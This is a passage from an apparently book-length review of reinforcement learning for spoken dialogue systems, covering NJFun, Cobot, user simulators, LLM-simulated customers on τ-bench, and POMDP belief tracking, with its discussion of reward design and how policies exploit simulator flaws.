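The learned policy started with the open greeting and became more restrictive when it had to repeat a question. If it had missed the activity, it listened only for activities. If it had missed the town, it usually asked for the town but also listened for the time. It confirmed details mainly when the recognizer's confidence was low. The cutoff depended on which detail it was confirming, how restrictively it had listened and whether there had been earlier trouble. In several states the two actions had identical values, so NJFun kept choosing between them at random.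 ELVIS learned the opposite of the open greeting, but the two systems differed in both task and reward, so it is unclear which difference was responsible.

### More completed tasks, unchanged ratings

Another 21 employees tested the learned policy on the same six tasks, in 124 calls. Task completion was 64 percent, compared with 52 percent in training. The difference was not quite statistically significant at the conventional 5 percent level (p = 0.059).

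Callers rated each call "good", "so-so" or "bad" when it ended and again in a web survey. The survey also asked whether it was easy to find a place, whether they knew what they could say, whether NJFun understood them, and whether they would use it regularly. Singh and colleagues compared the answers between training and testing, along with two measures from the logs. One gives partial credit for a search that was too broad but had no wrong details, and the other approximates how accurately NJFun recognized the three details.

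| Measure | Range | Training | Test | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task completion (the reward) | −1 to 1 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.059 |
| Completion with partial credit | −1 to 3 | 1.72 | 2.18 | 0.029 |
| Recognition of details | 0 to 3 | 2.48 | 2.67 | 0.038 |
| Good, so-so or bad | −1 to 1 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.42 |
| Easy to find a place | 1 to 5 | 3.38 | 3.39 | 0.98 |
| Knew what to say | 1 to 5 | 3.71 | 3.64 | 0.71 |
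| NJFun understood | 1 to 5 | 3.42 | 3.52 | 0.58 |
| Would use regularly | 1 to 5 | 2.87 | 2.72 | 0.55 |

All three measures from the logs improved, but none of the five subjective measures changed significantly, and three fell slightly. *Automatic Optimization of Dialogue Management* (Litman, Kearns and colleagues) reports that the satisfaction score, a sum of the survey answers out of 20, went from 13.38 to 13.29 (p = 0.86).

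The NJFun test was too small to show that callers didn't care whether the system succeeded. If completing a task moved a caller's verdict up one step, from "so-so" to "good", an increase of about 11 percentage points in completion would raise the average verdict by only about 0.11. The test could barely detect an increase of 0.23 in the completion measure, which has the same range as the verdicts, so it would probably have missed an increase of 0.11 in the verdicts.

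The reward also depended partly on things callers couldn't see. A caller who heard about the right winery in a list of wineries from all over New Jersey had the information they wanted, but the call counted as a failure. Callers' own reports of success, which were part of ELVIS's reward, are probably closer to what people think about when they rate a call.

Different rewards can lead to similar conclusions. In their earlier work on TOOT, the train schedule system, Singh and colleagues repeated most of their analyses using callers' reports of success instead of their willingness to use the system again. The results were basically the same, except that the length of the call mattered less. NJFun provides a different kind of evidence because people tried the new policy, and the researchers looked for improvement in both the logs and the ratings but found it only in the logs.

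In *Empirical Evaluation of a Reinforcement Learning Spoken Dialogue System*, Singh, Kearns and colleagues (2000) listed user satisfaction, task completion and, for commercial systems, sales as possible rewards. They could have used the same 311 calls to train a policy on the callers' ratings, but they tested only the policy trained on task completion. Nobody knows whether training on the ratings would have made callers happier. Singh and colleagues suggested investigating a learned reward function, like the one for ELVIS, next.

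The one change in the ratings was that test callers gave very high or very low answers less often than training callers on all five subjective measures. Singh and colleagues called this a "move to the middle" but had no firm explanation for it. One possibility is that random choices had made some training calls unusually smooth and others unusually frustrating, while the learned policy treated callers more consistently. But only 21 people took the test, and they may simply have been less inclined to give extreme answers.

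### Did the learned policy suit experienced callers?

The improvement varied across the six tasks. Singh and colleagues suspected that the policy suited people who already knew NJFun, since earlier research had found that beginners perform about as well as experts after two tasks. They therefore counted each person's first two calls as novice use and the other four as expert use.

| Calls | Training | Test | p |
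|---|---|---|---|
| First two ("novice") | 66% | 55% | < 0.3 |
| Last four ("expert") | 46% | 69% | < 0.001 |

The large gain in the last four calls may not be due to callers' experience. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, so the novice calls were always about a museum in Morristown and a cruise from Cape May. In training, people did worse in their last four calls than in their first two, which practice should not cause, so the later tasks were probably harder. The learned policy may have been better at hard tasks, or at the towns and activities in the later tasks, rather than at serving experienced callers. Randomizing the task order for each person would have separated these explanations.

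### The comparison with hand-designed policies

A random policy is a weak baseline, even when all its options are sensible. Singh and colleagues also wanted to compare the learned policy with policies that an expert might choose, without the expense of recruiting callers for each one. Because NJFun had chosen at random in training, some training calls happened to contain exactly the choices that a given policy would have made. The researchers averaged the results of those calls, which gives a fair estimate of how well that policy works.

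| Policy | Matching calls | Tasks completed | p, compared with learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 12 | 83% | |
| Always ask openly, always confirm | 11 | 64% | 0.30 |
| Always restrict, never confirm | 11 | 46% | 0.06 |
| Vary how openly to ask | 13 | 46% | 0.06 |
| Always ask openly, never confirm | 15 | 40% | 0.01 |
| Always restrict, always confirm | 5 | 20% | 0.01 |

The learned policy ranks first, but its 83 percent is almost certainly too high. The method is fair for a policy chosen in advance, but this one was selected in training because it looked best on the same 311 calls. Part of its apparent advantage is therefore luck that would not carry over to new callers. The MDP's prediction for this policy was 77 percent, and it achieved 64 percent with new callers.

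That is also the estimate for always asking openly and always confirming, a rule that a designer could write in one line. The estimate for this rule comes from only 11 calls, so either policy could be considerably better than the other. The experiment therefore gives no good evidence that learning found anything better than this rule, which Singh and colleagues noted was the most similar of the five to the learned policy. The evidence that the learned policy beat the other four is somewhat stronger, since their estimates were all below 50 percent.

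Singh and colleagues also checked the MDP's predictions against the training calls. They generated 1,000 random policies and compared the MDP's prediction for each one with the average result of the calls that matched it. The correlation was 0.31, and it rose to 0.5 for policies with more than ten matching calls. The MDP therefore reflected real patterns in the training calls, but it was built from those same calls, so the comparison doesn't test its predictions for new callers.

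### Cobot in the Living Room

LambdaMOO is a text-based online world that Pavel Curtis founded at Xerox PARC in 1990. It is laid out as a mansion, where people move between rooms, talk to whoever is there, and type verbs such as "hug" or "comfort" to act out gestures. From 1999, Cobot connected like any other user and spent most of its time in the Living Room, which usually held between five and 20 people.

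At first Cobot spoke only when someone addressed it. It kept statistics on who interacted with whom, and people could ask it who their closest "playmates" were or who behaved most like them. This made it very popular. *Cobot in LambdaMOO* (Isbell, Kearns and colleagues, 2006) reports that the share of events in the room directed at Cobot rose from three to more than 50 per thousand.

In May 2000 Cobot's designers let it speak unprompted and used reinforcement learning to decide what it should do. *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Isbell, Shelton et al., 2000) describes its nine actions. Four started a topic, either by proposing to discuss sports or politics or by quoting a sentence from one of those sections of the Boston Globe. Two started a "roll call", a local word game in which someone announces a sentiment, such as being tired of Monica Lewinsky, and everyone who shares it joins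 in. Cobot could also comment on the mood of the room, introduce two people, or stay silent. It chose an action only every few minutes because people in LambdaMOO had little patience with chatter from programs.

Anyone could type "reward" or "punish" to send Cobot a positive or negative number. Friendly and unfriendly gestures, such as a hug or a spank, also counted as feedback, but with less weight. Cobot credited all feedback to its most recent unprompted action. This was sometimes a mistake because Cobot also answered questions, and a hug for a good answer could reward an earlier roll call instead.

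### A separate policy for each user

NJFun used one policy for everybody, while Cobot learned a separate policy for each person who gave it feedback and combined the policies of whoever was in the room. The designers expected a few enthusiasts to provide most of the training and did not want Cobot to favor their preferences over everyone else's. Separate policies also kept the learning problem small, since a single policy would have needed to track which of about 250 people were present.

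Shelton (2000) argued more generally in *Balancing Multiple Sources of Reward in Reinforcement Learning* that combining several people's rewards into one number can discard vital information and lead to wrong solutions. For example, if one person rewards roll calls and another punishes them, the rewards sum to about zero, just as they would if nobody cared about roll calls.

Each person's policy depended on how active they were, how much others were addressing them, and how many of their usual companions were present. It also depended on the pace of conversation, the room Cobot was in, whether there had been roll calls lately, and the recent mood, as measured by verbs such as "grin". These features have too many possible values for a table like NJFun's, so Cobot kept a weight for each combination of feature and action. A positive weight made the action more likely when the feature was present.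 One feature was always on for each person, so its weights recorded what that person liked regardless of the situation.

### What Cobot learned from feedback

Over five months Cobot took 63,123 of these actions. People rewarded or punished it 3,171 times, about once every 20 actions, whereas NJFun had a reward for every call. Cobot's feedback came from 254 people, of whom 218 gave it 20 times or fewer and 15 gave it at least 50 times. For most people the learned policy stayed close to random, either because they had given too little feedback or because they had no consistent preferences.

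A few users did shape the policies Cobot learned for them. The most active, User M, gave feedback 594 times, almost a fifth of the total. User M liked roll calls, which Cobot's policy for User M chose 99 percent of the time. User S gave feedback only 69 times and preferred comments on the mood of the room. Cobot's policy for User S chose these 38 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for a random choice among nine actions. When either user entered the room, Cobot's behavior shifted towards their tastes, and it shifted back when they left.

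Some preferences depended on the situation. User O disliked roll calls, especially when there had already been several or when Cobot repeated one. User P followed Cobot to its "home", a room where it was usually alone, and rewarded different behavior there than in the Living Room.

Reinforcement learning normally counts as successful if the average reward rises, but Cobot's fell. Isbell and colleagues gave two reasons for not treating this as failure. People in LambdaMOO valued novelty, so an action that amused them in May could irritate them by September, and Cobot was always learning from preferences that had since changed. People also stopped giving feedback once Cobot did what they wanted. Users M and S gave less feedback of both kinds as the experiment went on, even though Cobot's behavior had come to match their preferences.

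The second explanation is plausible, but the data fit equally well with the possibility that Users M and S may have lost interest in training Cobot, or in Cobot itself. A user who says nothing gives a reward of zero, whether contented or bored. NJFun avoided this ambiguity because its reward didn't depend on whether users chose to comment.

Isbell and colleagues therefore judged Cobot by whether each policy matched the feedback behind it. For Users M and S, it matched very closely. This is good evidence that the learning method worked, but little evidence that people enjoyed Cobot's company more than they would have if it had acted randomly, since there was no second Living Room for comparison. Cobot also had no equivalent of NJFun's logs of completed tasks. Such logs could have shown whether Cobot improved, independently of what people chose to reward.

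The behavior that enthusiasts rewarded also affected other users. When User M was present, everyone in the room got more roll calls. Some users complained that Cobot had increased the amount of spam and changed how people talked to each other, although much of this came from people asking it for statistics. Its designers responded by adding a command to silence it for a while and by letting a group of regulars tell it to ignore particular people. Complaints made in ordinary conversation did not affect Cobot's training, because it learned only from the verbs that counted as reward or punishment.

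## Simulated users as training partners

ELVIS, NJFun and Cobot learned from people. In the same years, another group at AT&T began training dialogue policies against user simulators, which are programs that play the caller. Esther Levin, Roberto Pieraccini and Wieland Eckert started this work in 1997 and gave their fullest account in *A stochastic model of human-machine interaction for learning dialog strategies* (2000). They trained a policy for an air-travel information system without any live callers.

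### The cost of a call about flights

Levin and colleagues treated dialogue design as an optimization problem. They gave each call a cost to minimize, which is the same as a negative reward to maximize:

C = Wᵢ·Nᵢ + Wᵣ·Nᵣ + Wₒ·f(Nₒ) + Wₛ·Fₛ

Nᵢ is the number of turns, so its term penalizes taking up the caller's time. Nᵣ is the number of records the system retrieves, so its term penalizes broad database searches. Nₒ is the number of flights the system presents. The function f is zero for a handful of flights and rises steeply after that, because callers can't easily take in a long list over the telephone. Fₛ penalizes ending the call without presenting any flights. The designers chose the four weights.

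Suppose a request matches 40 flights, and the system receives a 1-point penalty for each turn and a 10-point penalty for reading out all 40. If asking about the departure time would cut the list to four, the policy should ask, because the question adds a 1-point penalty but avoids the 10-point one. If only four flights match to begin with, the same question wastes a turn.

The learned strategy asked callers what they wanted, then asked for any missing details before searching. If too many flights matched, it asked for another restriction, and if none matched, it suggested dropping one. It then presented the flights and closed the call. Several research groups had designed similar strategies by hand, so a simple formula could evidently produce fairly complex behavior, although none of its four terms measured whether the caller was pleased.

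### Why researchers needed simulators

Recordings show only how people responded to what a system actually said. If it never asked for two cities at once, they can't show how callers would answer. Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues (2006) added in *A survey of statistical user simulation techniques* that the available collections were far too small to cover the possible situations, and that the best strategy might not appear in them.

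NJFun could learn from 311 calls because its designers had left it only 42 choices, each between two actions. Larger problems quickly require more calls than such experiments can provide. In *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies* (2005), Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues used a flight-booking task with four details, each of which could be unknown, known or confirmed, giving 3⁴ = 81 states. In one turn the system could request, implicitly confirm, explicitly confirm or ignore each detail. This gives 256 actions, with hanging up replacing the empty turn, and 20,736 pairs of state and action. Even after simple rules excluded the senseless pairs, each policy trained on 100,000 simulated calls.

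In *Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System* (2007), Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues estimated that training a policy requires around 10,000 dialogues, while a typical collection contains around 1,000. Their own policy took about 25,000 dialogues to settle. They later tested it with volunteers who made four calls each. At that rate, training it would have taken more than 6,000 people.

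### From word-for-word habits to goals

Most of these simulators exchange dialogue acts with the system instead of words. A dialogue act is a label for what an utterance does, so "I want to go to London" becomes "provide destination: London". The simulator therefore doesn't have to generate realistic speech, and researchers can imitate recognition errors by corrupting some of the acts.

The simplest simulators are n-gram models, which predict the user's next act from the last few acts. Eckert, Levin and Pieraccini proposed a bigram model in 1997. It uses only the probability P(user act | system act), which researchers can estimate by counting how often each reply follows each prompt in recorded dialogues. The replies suit the question, but the simulated user has no goal, so it may ask for London in one turn and Paris in the next.

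For their air-travel policy, Levin and colleagues limited simulated callers to replies a designer would expect. When the system asked for a detail, one probability determined whether the caller supplied it and another determined how many further details the caller volunteered. According to Schatzmann, Georgila and Young, in *Quantitative Evaluation of User Simulation Techniques for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2005), Levin's group estimated a few of these probabilities from recordings of people asking about flights and set the rest by common sense. The simulated callers still changed their goals or repeated themselves, which could make calls very long.

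Goal-directed simulators fix the caller's goal at the start. Konrad Scheffler and Steve Young mapped every path a caller might take through a dialogue, learned the probability of each path from data, and used rules to keep the caller's choices consistent with the goal. This produced coherent callers, but each new task required a new map. Olivier Pietquin instead made Levin's probabilities depend on the goal, which works for any task of this type. His simulated callers could drop a low-priority preference, such as flying with British Airways, and could hang up after repeating themselves too often. Pietquin chose all the probabilities by hand.

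### The agenda

The agenda-based simulator gives the simulated user a goal and a stack of things still to say. It takes items off the top of the stack to form each reply. After the system responds, the simulator adds new items to the top or removes items that no longer matter.

In the example that Schatzmann and colleagues gave, a visitor to a town wants a central bar that serves beer, and needs its name, address and phone number. (The same system also found restaurants and hotels.) The agenda changes as follows:

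| Point in the conversation | Agenda, from the top |
|---|---|
| Start | Say "bar"; say "beer"; say "central"; ask name; ask address; ask phone; goodbye |
| System takes "beer" for "wine" and asks about price | Correct to "beer"; say "cheap"; say "central"; ask name; ask address; ask phone; goodbye |
| System asks whether "beer" is right | Say yes; say "cheap"; say "central"; ask name; ask address; ask phone; goodbye |
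| System recommends Murphy's on Main Square | Ask phone; goodbye |
| System gives the number | Goodbye |

The simulated visitor begins by taking two items off the stack and asking for a bar that serves beer. The system's reply contains a mistake and a question about price, so the visitor adds a correction to the top of the stack, with the answer about price beneath it, and gives only the correction on that turn. After the system checks the drink, the visitor takes off three items at once, confirming the beer and asking for somewhere cheap in the center. The system then recommends a bar by name and gives its address, so the visitor removes its requests for both from the stack without making them.

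The number of items in a reply is random and usually small, and it determines how much initiative the simulated user takes. A bigram model would have lost the question about price by the time the visitor had corrected the drink, whereas the stack keeps the answer until a reply has room for it.

Schatzmann and colleagues had no recordings for their town guide, so they set all of their simulator's probabilities by hand. They noted that nobody had tested policies from earlier hand-set simulators, including Levin's, on real users. They used their simulator to train a POMDP dialogue manager, which allows for misheard speech by choosing actions based on how likely each possible user goal is. Forty people then made 160 calls, and the system recommended a correct venue in 145 of them (91 percent), even though the recognizer got about 30 percent of words wrong. A simulator with hand-set probabilities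 can therefore train a policy that works with real users. The test included no other policy, so it doesn't show whether a designer could have written a better one.

### Do simulated users behave like people?

A good simulated user should give plausible replies, stay consistent within a call, and vary between calls as much as real callers do. Schatzmann and colleagues fitted three simulators to 90 percent of 697 recorded calls to four American travel-booking systems and tested them on the rest. At each point in a test call, they compared the simulator's reply with the person's. They measured precision, the share of the simulated acts that matched the person's, and recall, the share of the person's acts that the simulator predicted.

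| Simulator | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Bigram | 18% | 22% |
| Levin | 38% | 32% |
| Pietquin | 40% | 33% |

These scores understate how good the simulators are, because a person could sensibly have replied in several ways and the test accepts only one. The ranking is more informative than the scores themselves. But a simulator could also score well by always giving the most common reply, and a policy trained on it would be unprepared for users who reply differently.

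The researchers therefore also generated 150 calls with each simulator and compared their overall statistics with those of human calls. These simple statistics were enough to tell the two apart. The simulated calls varied too little in length. The Levin and Pietquin callers reached their goals more often than real callers but took longer, probably because real people hang up when a call is going badly. The simulated callers also made too few requests that the systems couldn't interpret, such as asking for a window seat.

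### Policies that exploit the simulator

Until 2005, researchers usually tested a policy on the same simulator they had used to train it, which inflated the results. In the flight-booking experiment, Schatzmann and colleagues gave a system 25 points for each detail it obtained and another 25 for each one it confirmed, and subtracted 1 point for each action it took. The policy trained on the bigram simulator scored 129.9 with that simulator but 62.9 with Pietquin's. The best of the four hand-designed systems had scored 108.2 with people.

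The bigram policy failed because it had learned, in many states, to mention a detail for implicit confirmation and then wait for a reply. In the recordings, systems usually combined such a remark with a question, which people answered. The bigram simulator did not track which part of the turn had prompted the answer, so it often replied to the remark alone. Pietquin's simulated callers usually stayed silent after such a remark, so the policy repeatedly wasted turns.

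All three learned policies shared a different fault, which testing them on each other's simulators could not reveal. They opened by asking for all four flight details at once. On average they requested more than 90 percent of the unknown details in each state, compared with 24 to 43 percent for the hand-designed systems. Real callers would probably have forgotten some of the questions, confused the recognizer or hung up, but none of the simulators made long lists of questions harder to answer. Because the reward penalized every turn, asking everything at once was the best policy for these simulated callers.

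Policies trained on the Levin and Pietquin simulators also worked with the bigram simulator. This is weak evidence that they would work with people, because the bigram simulator is an undemanding test.

### From simulators to people

In *Using Dialogue Acts in dialogue strategy learning* (2008), Matthew Frampton trained policies on simulated users fitted to flight-booking calls, then tested them on real users who wanted tourist information. The policy that kept track of recent dialogue acts did better than the hand-written and other learned policies in the test, mainly because it recovered better from misunderstandings.

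Schatzmann and Young (2009), in *The Hidden Agenda User Simulation Model*, examined how simulator quality affected the outcome. They fitted the agenda simulator's probabilities to the 160 calls from the earlier town-guide test and trained a policy on it for 150,000 simulated calls. The reward was 100 points for success, minus 1 point per turn. They trained another policy on a simulator whose rules they had refined by hand over several months. Then 36 people made two calls with each policy.

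In calls with people, the policy trained on the fitted simulator averaged 83 points, and the policy trained on the hand-written simulator averaged 72. Callers believed they had completed the task in 97 percent of calls with the first policy and 83 percent with the second, and they rated the first as easier to use. Fitting a simulator to about 1,800 recorded utterances from real people thus produced a better policy than spending months writing a simulator's rules by hand. Schatzmann and Young also wrote a complete dialogue policy by hand but tested it only in simulation, so the experiment doesn't show that learning a policy works better than designing one.

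Neither simulator predicted the scores well. When recognition was nearly perfect, the three policies in the test averaged about 80 points with people. The hand-written simulator had predicted about 95, and the fitted one less than 60. The fitted simulator was less accurate but had trained the better policy, perhaps because its callers were more varied and difficult and so gave the policy more practice.

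The simulations also overestimated the benefit of training with recognition errors. They predicted that a third policy, trained on the fitted simulator with 25 percent of its acts corrupted, would do best at realistic error rates. With people, it scored lower on most measures, including satisfaction, than the policy trained without errors. Real callers coped with misrecognition much better than simulated ones.

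### Where satisfaction can enter

Task success is easier to measure with simulated callers than with live ones. The program draws the simulated caller's goal at random, so it can check exactly whether the system met that goal, and it can count turns just as easily. But a simulated caller provides no human opinion of the conversation, so people's reactions can influence training only through the data behind the simulator and the reward that the designers choose.

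Recorded dialogues can show some dissatisfaction. If callers hung up after repeating themselves, a simulator fitted to the recordings can do the same, and the policy will lose the reward for success. But a caller who resents every question and stays on the line looks the same in the data as a contented one. The recordings also lack reactions to behavior that earlier systems never produced, such as opening with four questions, and discovering new behavior was one of the main reasons for using simulators.

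The learned policy also depends on the reward. Schatzmann and colleagues gave 20 points for success and subtracted 1 per turn, a formula they called "arbitrary". Under that formula, an extra question is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by more than five percentage points. Schatzmann and Young gave 100 points for success, which lowers the threshold to one percentage point, so their policy should be much more likely to ask further questions. Nobody had asked callers, in either case, how many questions a correct answer was worth. Rieser and Lemon did better with their car music player by fitting the reward to people's ratings before training on simulated users.

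The 2009 test shows why success in the simulator is a poor measure of what callers think. Callers who used the system with the best policy believed they had succeeded in 97 percent of calls, but they had fully succeeded in only 87.5 percent. Some did not notice that the venue was wrong, and others forgot to ask for everything on their task sheet. The simulated user checks every detail, so it would have counted all of these calls as failures.

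### Language models as simulated users

A large language model can play a customer in a conversation, writing in ordinary language from only a short description of what the customer wants. Researchers had already made two chatbots talk to each other in 2016, but language models made simulated users much easier to set up, and developers now use them to test and train AI agents. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) reported consistent differences between simulated users and people. Two larger studies in 2026 measured such differences on τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles customer service for a shop or an airline while a language model plays the customer. The agent passes if the company's database ends up in the right state.

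Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in the 165 tasks and compared them with 31 language models in the same role. They combined measures of behavior, success rates and ratings into an index of similarity to people, from 0 to 100. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 against each other, and the best model, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. The simulated customers were too cooperative and too alike. They tended to give all their information at the start, and when the agent made a mistake, they tried something else without objecting as people would have. The agents succeeded more often with them than with people.

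More capable models did not reliably simulate customers better, except within OpenAI's GPT series. Special training didn't help either. Four models that developers had tuned to imitate users or behave more like people scored between 46.9 and 67.2, while Qwen2.5-7B, a small general model, scored 69.5.

Unlike older simulators, language models can also fill in a satisfaction survey. Their answers are only predictions of what a customer would say, so using them as a reward has the same weakness as using a PARADISE function. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 overrated the agent's human-likeness by 55 percent of the rating scale and its overall performance by 18 percent. Errors that differ this much between questions could change which conversations score highest, whereas a uniform error would not. The automatic database check cannot replace the survey, because its results were largely unrelated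 to how people judged the quality of the conversations.

In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues found that changing only the model that played the customer moved the same agent's success rate from 67 to 76 percent across τ-bench's 115 retail tasks. They then gave 18 of the tasks to people, three from each of six levels of difficulty. At the level where the agent had succeeded in 60 percent of simulated runs, it succeeded in only 39 percent with Americans. Where it had failed in every simulated run, it succeeded in 31 percent. Part of this last gap may be chance, since the researchers picked those tasks because all five simulated runs had failed. The errors largely canceled out in the average, which was 50 percent by construction in simulation and 45 percent with people. A simulator can therefore produce a nearly correct overall success rate while being wrong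 about most of the tasks.

People in both studies were acting out instructions, so they had no money or travel plans at stake. Real customers might be more impatient, which could make the true gap wider. The gap also varied with the speaker's dialect. The agent succeeded in 51 percent of tasks with speakers of Standard American English and 39 percent with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulated results were off by an average of 12 percentage points per difficulty level for the first group and 20 for the second, so developers who rely on simulated customers are most likely to miss failures that affect the people their agent serves worst.

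## POMDP dialogue managers and misheard speech

An MDP dialogue policy chooses each action based on a single recorded state. If a caller says "Italian" and the recognizer outputs "Indian", the state records Indian food, and the policy picks the best action for the wrong request. From about 2000, researchers replaced the single state with probabilities over all possible states. Their model is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), and the probabilities are its belief state.

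### What a single state leaves out

Recognition errors were common even in commercial systems. Williams (2010) reported in *A case study of applying decision theory in the real world* that telephone systems in use at AT&T correctly recognized about 92 percent of answers to yes-or-no questions. The figure was only about 78 percent for answers to "How may I help you?" or to a request for a city and state. Some errors occurred because callers added unexpected details, hesitated or spoke to someone else in the room.

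A recognizer gives each guess a confidence score, and conventional systems accept guesses above a cutoff and reject the rest. Every cutoff accepts some errors and rejects some correct guesses. NJFun improved on this by including confidence in its state, so it could learn when to confirm a town name it may have misheard. But its state left out the recognizer's other guesses, and it couldn't combine weak evidence from several turns. If a recognizer outputs "Boston" twice with low confidence, a system with a cutoff may discard it both times, although the repetition is fairly good evidence that the caller wants Boston.

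One recognition error can also derail a whole call. Williams described a travel system at Carnegie Mellon University that asked a caller for their name and recognized the answer as "Athens in Akron". It asked whether the caller meant Athens in Georgia or in Greece, didn't accept "neither", and then started to book a flight from Athens.

### The belief update

A POMDP system revises its belief in every possible state after each turn, using Bayes' rule:

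b′(s′) = k · P(o′ | s′, a) · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · b(s)

Here b(s) is the probability of state s before the turn, and b′(s′) is the probability of state s′ after it. The system's last action is a, and the recognizer's output is o′. P(s′ | s, a) is the transition probability, as in an MDP. The sum over all the old states s gives the probability of s′ before the system accounts for the recognizer's output. P(o′ | s′, a) is the probability of that output if s′ is the true state. The constant k makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

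Suppose that someone calls a restaurant line from a noisy street and wants either Italian or Indian food. The caller won't change their mind, so the sum is just the old belief. The system asks what food they would like, and the recognizer outputs "Indian". The system then asks "Did you say Indian?", and the recognizer outputs "no, Italian". With invented probabilities, the beliefs change as follows:

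| | Italian | Indian |
|---|---|---|
| Belief at the start | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Chance of the output "Indian" | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Belief × chance | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Belief after turn 1 (k = 2) | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Chance of the output "no, Italian" | 0.72 | 0.02 |
| Belief × chance | 0.288 | 0.012 |
| Belief after turn 2 (k = 3.33) | 0.96 | 0.04 |

The reward is 20 points for success minus 1 per turn, so booking an Indian restaurant after turn 1 has an expected reward of 0.60 × 20 − 1 = 11. Suppose the system instead asks one confirming question, and the recognizer outputs the caller's true answer 72 percent of the time, the opposite answer 2 percent of the time, and nothing usable otherwise. If the system then books a restaurant serving whichever food is more likely, it will be right 87.6 percent of the time. The expected reward is 0.876 × 20 − 2 = 15.5, so the system should confirm.

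After turn 2, the dialogue manager should book an Italian restaurant. Even a question certain to reveal the truth would raise the chance of success by only four percentage points, and an extra turn needs a gain of five to be justified. With this reward, no question is worth asking once the belief in one option passes 95 percent.

Designers don't need a special rule for corrections, because the formula that raised the belief that the caller wants Indian food also lowers it. But the formula treats recognition errors in different turns as independent. If the recognizer keeps making the same mistake because of a caller's accent, the system will assign a higher and higher probability to the wrong answer.

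Working systems also use more of the recognizer's output than the example does. A recognizer usually produces a list of guesses with a probability for each. When the top guess is wrong, the right one is further down the list about half the time, according to Williams. An answer that comes second in two lists in a row can therefore end up the most likely overall. The systems also use information about what callers tend to say. After "Where are you flying to?", a destination is a more plausible reply than a departure city, even if the recognizer gives the destination a slightly lower score.

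### Too many states

The restaurant example has two states, so one number describes the belief and a policy only needs cutoffs for that number. Realistic tasks have far more states. A travel system with four slots and 1,000 possible values for each has 10¹² possible goals, and the caller's last utterance can also take about 10¹² forms. A belief update that considers every combination of old and new goals and old and new utterances needs about 10⁴⁸ steps, which no computer could perform between two turns of a call.

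Finding the best policy is harder still, because the policy must specify an action for every possible set of probabilities, not just for every state. Exact methods work only on very small problems. A group at Cambridge University led by Steve Young developed two approximations and used them in a telephone guide to the city's restaurants, hotels and other places.

The Hidden Information State (HIS) model groups the caller's possible goals. At the start of a call, they are all in one group. If the recognizer outputs "Indian", the system splits the group into goals that include Indian food and goals that don't. If the recognizer then outputs "cheap", the system can split both groups again. The evidence so far doesn't distinguish between the goals in a group, so the system updates them all with one calculation. Young (2010), in *Still Talking to Machines (Cognitively Speaking)*, put the number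 of groups at 300 to 3,000, with the system dropping the least likely ones. The HIS model can represent links between details, such as a shortage of cheap hotels in the center, but it assumes that callers rarely change their goals.

The Bayesian Update of Dialogue State (BUDS) model instead tracks about 20 details separately, such as food, price and area. Each depends on the type of venue, but the model otherwise treats them as mostly independent, so a belief about area doesn't affect a belief about price. This simplification ignores some real connections between details, but makes it much easier to allow for callers who change their minds, for example from Indian food to Chinese.

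### Learning in a summary space

A system needs detailed beliefs to understand the caller, but much less information to decide what to do next. Williams's example was a weather service for N cities. The system can ask for the city, or it can confirm or give the forecast for any of the N cities, which makes 1 + 2N actions. But there is little reason to confirm any city except the most likely one, so the useful actions are to ask, confirm the most likely city, or give its forecast. The choice depends mainly on how likely that city is.

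This shorter description is called a summary space. The system tracks its beliefs in full, condenses them into a few features, uses the policy to pick a general action such as "confirm", and then fills in the details. Young and colleagues say there are usually five to 25 features, mostly chosen by hand, so the designers still decide which differences between situations the policy can learn from.

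The standard HIS system divided its summary space into regions. For each action in each region, it learned a Q-value, the expected total reward, by averaging the rewards that followed. With five features and ten actions, 750 to 1,000 regions were enough, but training took about 100,000 simulated dialogues.

BUDS learned its policy directly through an algorithm called natural actor-critic. Its policy gives each action a probability:

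π(a | b, θ) = e^(θ·φₐ(b)) / Σ e^(θ·φₐ′(b))

Here φₐ(b) is the list of features that matter for action a, θ is a list of adjustable weights, and the sum runs over all actions a′. The system runs a batch of dialogues and estimates which small change in θ would raise the average reward fastest. Actions that preceded above-average total rewards become more likely. The "natural" part adjusts the step for how strongly each weight affects the policy's probabilities. The algorithm spends less time on unpromising actions than a method that explores purely at random, but it needed about as many dialogues.

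Gaussian-process learning makes better use of each dialogue. It assumes that an action has similar Q-values in similar belief states, with similarity defined by a function called a kernel. If confirming worked well when the estimated probability that the user wanted Indian food was 0.60, the algorithm also raises its estimate for confirming at 0.62. It also calculates how uncertain each estimate is, so the system can explore where its estimates are most uncertain. Young reported that this method and a related one could cut the number of training dialogues by a factor of ten or more. Researchers used Gaussian-process learning to train one policy directly with people, but in 2013 Young and colleagues still listed learning fast enough to train on real users as an open challenge.

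### The price of a turn

The usual reward in these systems resembles the one in the restaurant example. In *Optimisation for POMDP-based Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Gašić, Jurčíček and colleagues (2011) gave −1 for each turn before the last, and 20 for success or 0 for failure on the last turn. Omitting the penalty on the last turn adds one point to every call, so it doesn't change which policy is best.

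Among successful calls, a five-turn call scores five points more than a ten-turn call, even if the longer one was friendlier or the caller wanted to hear about more restaurants. The reward also favors short failures. Suppose a caller on a bad line has a 30 percent chance of success if the system continues for eight more turns. Continuing has an expected reward of about 0.3 × 20 − 8 = −2, compared with 0 for hanging up immediately, so a system that can hang up should. Young described a version of the reward with a large penalty for failure. If that penalty were 20 points, continuing would have an expected reward of −16 and hanging up a reward of −20, so the system should keep trying. Whether the system keeps trying to help callers on bad lines can therefore depend on the penalty its designers choose.

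Callers had no say in what counted as success either. In its simulations, the Cambridge group defined a dialogue as successful if the system offered a suitable venue and gave all the further information that the simulated user wanted.

### Simulations and recruited callers

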